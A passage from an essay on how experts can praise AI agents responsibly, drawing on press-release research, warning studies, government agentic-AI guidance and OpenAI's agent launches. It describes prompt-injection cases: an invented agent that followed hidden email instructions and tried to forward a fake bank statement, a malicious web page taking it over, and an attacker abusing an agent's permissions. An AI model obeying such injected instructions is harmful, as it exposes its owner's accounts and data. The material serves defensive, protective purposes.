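| Press releases that got news coverage | 53% | 56% | 66% | 52% |
| News stories that included such a sentence | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The first two columns of figures compare the groups as randomly assigned, and neither difference between them is statistically significant. But the trial was not very sensitive, because press offices rejected some suggestions and often included the sentence without prompting. The last two columns compare press releases by what they actually contained and show much larger differences, but releases with the sentence may have differed from the others in other ways.

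Four out of five news stories left out the cautionary sentence even when the press release included it. They kept cautious headline wording more often. For observational studies, 56 per cent of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23 per cent when it wasn't. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that experts should put the caution in the main claim rather than at the end.

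Press offices can change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in exaggerated causal claims after the 2014 study of health news, although other influences could have contributed.

Journalists decide whether to cover a press release, while how far a social media post spreads depends on other users and ranking software. A careful post could lose more readers than a careful press release. Those readers might turn to someone less careful, since people who installed OpenClaw could find plenty of videos promising an AI employee. So an expert has good reason to keep a post lively by including the strange story or impressive result that made the agent worth writing about. Adams and colleagues cite research in which caveats made scientists seem less confident without making news stories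 less interesting.

A careful post may prevent many risky connections even if it reaches fewer people. In an invented example, an unqualified post leads 1,000 people to install an agent, and 300 of them connect their main mailbox. A careful post leads 700 people to install it, and 70 of them connect theirs. The careful post loses 30 per cent of the new users but prevents more than three-quarters of the risky connections. The careful post would look worse if it put off many people who would have used the agent safely.

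### Do warnings change what people do?

People can notice a warning and carry on as before. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as searching for products or getting medical advice. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In another study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Both results fit the idea that warnings can change awareness more than behaviour. But few of the studies measured suspicion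 directly, so when a warning failed, researchers often couldn't tell whether people had missed it or noticed it but not acted on it.

More specific information looks more promising. When researchers told people where a system tended to fail, they caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. When answers cited sources, people were also less likely to rely on wrong ones, probably because they could check them more easily. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

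For agents, this suggests showing the owner the exact email and its recipient before the agent sends it, because these are easier to check than an explanation of why the agent wrote it. This is an inference, since the review covers chatbots and other advisers, not agents with access to someone's accounts.

Friction, such as a confirmation step, can stop an action that a warning wouldn't. Too much friction seems to wear people down, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggested. Confirmation steps are probably most useful when they are rare and come before serious actions. An expert can recommend settings that work this way, but can't make readers pay attention to each request.

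### Declaring an interest

Readers should know if an expert owns shares in the developer, has worked for it or has received free use of the product. Doctors, for example, might have read ghostwritten articles on hormone therapy more sceptically if they had known that the drug company Wyeth was behind them.

Readers can learn from a declaration of interests which way an expert might lean, but not how far to discount the praise or how well the expert tested the system. Nobody seems to have tested whether such declarations change the permissions people give an agent. A researcher with no financial stake may know less about an agent's security than an employee who has spent months attacking it, so "I have no connection with the company" shouldn't replace an account of what the researcher tried.

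### What existing guidelines ask for

Stem cell scientists have faced a similar problem, because desperate patients may act on early results. In its 2016 guidelines, which Intemann quotes, the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked researchers to promote "accurate, balanced, and responsive public representations of their work". It also asked them to monitor how others portray their work and not to underplay risks and uncertainties.

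Intemann doubts that balance is enough. In a study of news about the gene-editing method CRISPR, 61 per cent of articles discussed risks or other concerns. But many of them singled out "designer babies", which were a more distant prospect than problems such as edits in the wrong place. Similarly, a post about a new agent could spend half its length on whether agents will become conscious and never mention that the new agent can send email.

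The duty to monitor could apply well to experts who praise someone else's agent. If a news site quotes the praise and drops the warning, as some coverage did with Karpathy's remarks about agents, the expert is well placed to object. Nobody can correct every copy of a popular post, but asking the largest outlets to restore the warning takes little time.

Official guidance on agents is stricter. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should give an agent little access at first, expand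 it gradually, and withdraw it if the agent fails. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

One of its scenarios involves an agent that approves purchases. The organisation gives it access to email, contracts and financial systems to save trouble, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

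The guidance also advises developers to avoid persuasive language when they describe a tool to an agent, because agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Persuasive descriptions may influence human readers in a similar way.

The agencies wrote mainly for governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so home users would have to adapt the advice. The advice describes possible failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. An organisation that followed it strictly might also give up valuable uses, such as having an agent look for security flaws in sensitive code. The advice to start with limited access and expand it as evidence accumulates is easier to defend than a permanent ban on sensitive work.

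It recommends that organisations use only components whose risks the owner understands and accepts, including possible effects outside the system. This is a useful check on careless adoption, but the owner's acceptance doesn't replace the consent of customers or strangers who might be harmed.

### OpenAI's cautions about ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and complete tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) invited users to ask it to check their calendar and brief them on client meetings, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients.

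The same day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that he would describe the agent to his family as "cutting edge and experimental". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*, he said he wouldn't yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information, until OpenAI had been able to study and improve it "in the wild". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reports that he also described how prompt injection could expose users' data if they let the agent handle their email unsupervised.

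Altman's warning was better than a general statement that AI makes mistakes, because it named uses to avoid and explained how an attack could work, even though such caution was unlikely to help sell the product. But "a lot of personal information" is vague, and a calendar full of client meetings might well qualify. Someone who saw only the launch announcement could have started with a task that Altman's post seemed to advise against. Studying the agent "in the wild" also meant that early users would help find its faults, perhaps harming people who had never signed up.

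OpenAI combined warnings with safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* reports that the agent asked for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase, and had a "Watch Mode" that required active supervision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a technical report, describes other restrictions, such as limited network access for the tool that ran programs.

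Three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that also included an agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly left prompt injection to the July system card. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, then posted a much fuller account. In December, OpenAI acknowledged in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a more useful browser agent is also a more valuable target for attackers. Security specialists could piece this together, but ordinary users deciding whether to switch on the agent needed the main points in the launch post.

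Companies may also hope that a warning will protect them legally. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The ruling suggests that accurate information in another place may not excuse a misleading message, though it doesn't settle what an independent expert owes readers.

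### An enthusiastic post, rewritten

Suppose a respected AI researcher spends a weekend with an agent called Lantern, which doesn't exist, and writes this:

> Lantern is unreal. It sorted my inbox, drafted a week of replies and fixed a bug in my website that I'd been stuck on for a month. This is the assistant we've been waiting for. Setup takes ten minutes. Go and try it!

Every factual statement in the post could be true. A reader still wouldn't know that the inbox contained invented messages, or that the researcher had used a spare laptop. A more responsible version might read:

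> Lantern is the most interesting software I've used this year, but I don't trust it with my real email yet. I tested version 0.8.2 from 5 to 7 June 2026 on a spare laptop, with a copy of my website and a new email account containing 200 made-up messages. It could read mail and write drafts, but not send or delete anything, and I gave it no passwords, payment cards or add-ons. It finished 33 of 40 jobs and fixed a bug I hadn't been able to fix for a month. Nothing went badly wrong, but 40 jobs is too few to rule out a disaster in one job out of 14. I also sent it six emails with hidden instructions. It followed the instructions in one and tried to forward a fake bank statement, which failed only because I hadn't let it send mail. I think it's worth trying if you can set up a spare machine and a test account, but I wouldn't connect it to your main inbox, a work account or anything else with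 other people's messages. If you'd need someone to install it for you, I'd wait. I'd reconsider using real email if outside testers attacked it for a month and published what got through, and if it couldn't send anything without showing me first. If it opens a file I haven't given it access to, I'll stop using it. Lantern's developers gave me $50 of free credit, and I have no other connection with them.

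The first sentence contains both the praise and the limit, so a person who quotes it will probably repeat both, unlike someone who shared only the first of Karpathy's two posts.

When experts report which version of a system they tested, readers can check whether the results still apply. The OpenClaw flaw that let attackers take over an agent through a web link affected versions before 2026.1.29, so a test of an older version would have been a poor guide to the fixed one, and vice versa. The test date also helps, because an online service can change without a new version number.

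Listing the permissions shows readers what the test could and couldn't reveal. Since Lantern wasn't allowed to delete anything, the weekend gave no evidence of whether it would delete the wrong messages. Leaving out add-ons matters because they are hard to vet. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes a comparison of three tools that scanned OpenClaw skills for malicious behaviour. Of the skills flagged by at least one tool, more than 80 per cent were flagged by only one, and fewer than 1 per cent by all three.

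The figure of one job in 14 comes from the same calculation as the earlier example of fifty clean runs. Six attempted attacks are too few to estimate how often attacks work, and a determined attacker would try more than six. But the one that succeeded is enough to show that this version shouldn't have permission to send real mail unsupervised.

The advice to wait doesn't stop anyone from installing Lantern, and it applies only to people who would depend on somebody else to set the agent's permissions, though some readers will find it patronising. The researcher should be willing to withdraw the advice when a safer version appears, so the post describes the evidence that would justify withdrawing it.

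### Correcting the post

Now suppose that on 18 June security researchers show that a malicious web page can take control of Lantern. The researcher should correct the post the next day, even if the developers haven't finished investigating:

> Stop using Lantern 0.8.2, even on a spare laptop. A malicious web page can take it over and use every account you've connected. I recommended a spare laptop on 8 June, but that doesn't protect your accounts from this attack. If you installed Lantern, close it and take the computer offline. Then, on another device, open the settings of each account you connected and remove Lantern's access. Replace any passwords or keys you gave it. Check your sent mail for messages you didn't write, and warn anyone whose information may have leaked. If you get stuck, leave the computer off and ask someone you trust to help. Don't start Lantern again until there's a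 fix that people outside the company have tested. I don't yet know whether earlier versions have the same problem. I'll post an update on 26 June even if there's no news.

The correction should appear at the top of the original post and as a new post on every site where the praise appeared. The researcher could also ask the people who shared the praise most widely to share the correction. Quietly deleting the original would leave existing users uninformed, and copies would keep circulating.

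Clear instructions matter because, as *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* points out, people may not recognise the danger, may not know the remedy, or may be unable to carry it out. A post that says only "I no longer recommend Lantern" addresses none of these problems, so it does little for somebody whose agent is still running.

An expert who warns people quickly may be wrong, since the first reports of a flaw are sometimes mistaken. In this case, a false alarm does fairly little harm, because people can reconnect their accounts later. An expert can recommend disconnecting the agent before knowing all the details, as long as they say in the post what is still uncertain. Naming the affected version should also discourage readers from concluding that every agent has the same fault.

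### Which parts rest on evidence?

No study has tested this whole format on people choosing an agent's permissions. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal:

| Element | Main support |
|---|---|
| Report results as numbers and ranges | Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, mostly on official statistics |
| Put the caution in the main claim | Mostly non-random comparisons of press releases and news by Adams and colleagues |
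| Describe specific failures | A few studies of AI users, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues |
| Name the version, date, test conditions and permissions | Judgement, supported by known flaws in particular versions |
| Say who should wait | Judgement about who can limit or undo the damage |
| State what would change the author's mind | Judgement; the 2026 guidance similarly ties wider access to continued evaluation |
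| Declare interests | Judgement about what readers are entitled to know |
| Correct the claim promptly and personally | Research on false claims, in which delay weakened corrections and the original source was more persuasive |
| Tell current users what to do | Judgement about the obstacles that non-technical users face |

On platforms without room for all of this, a shorter post could keep the opening sentence, add "tested on a spare laptop with made-up email, and it couldn't send or delete anything", and link to the rest. Many people won't follow the link, so the permissions should stay in the post. They are the part a reader is most likely to copy, and they limit the damage even if the expert has overestimated the agent.
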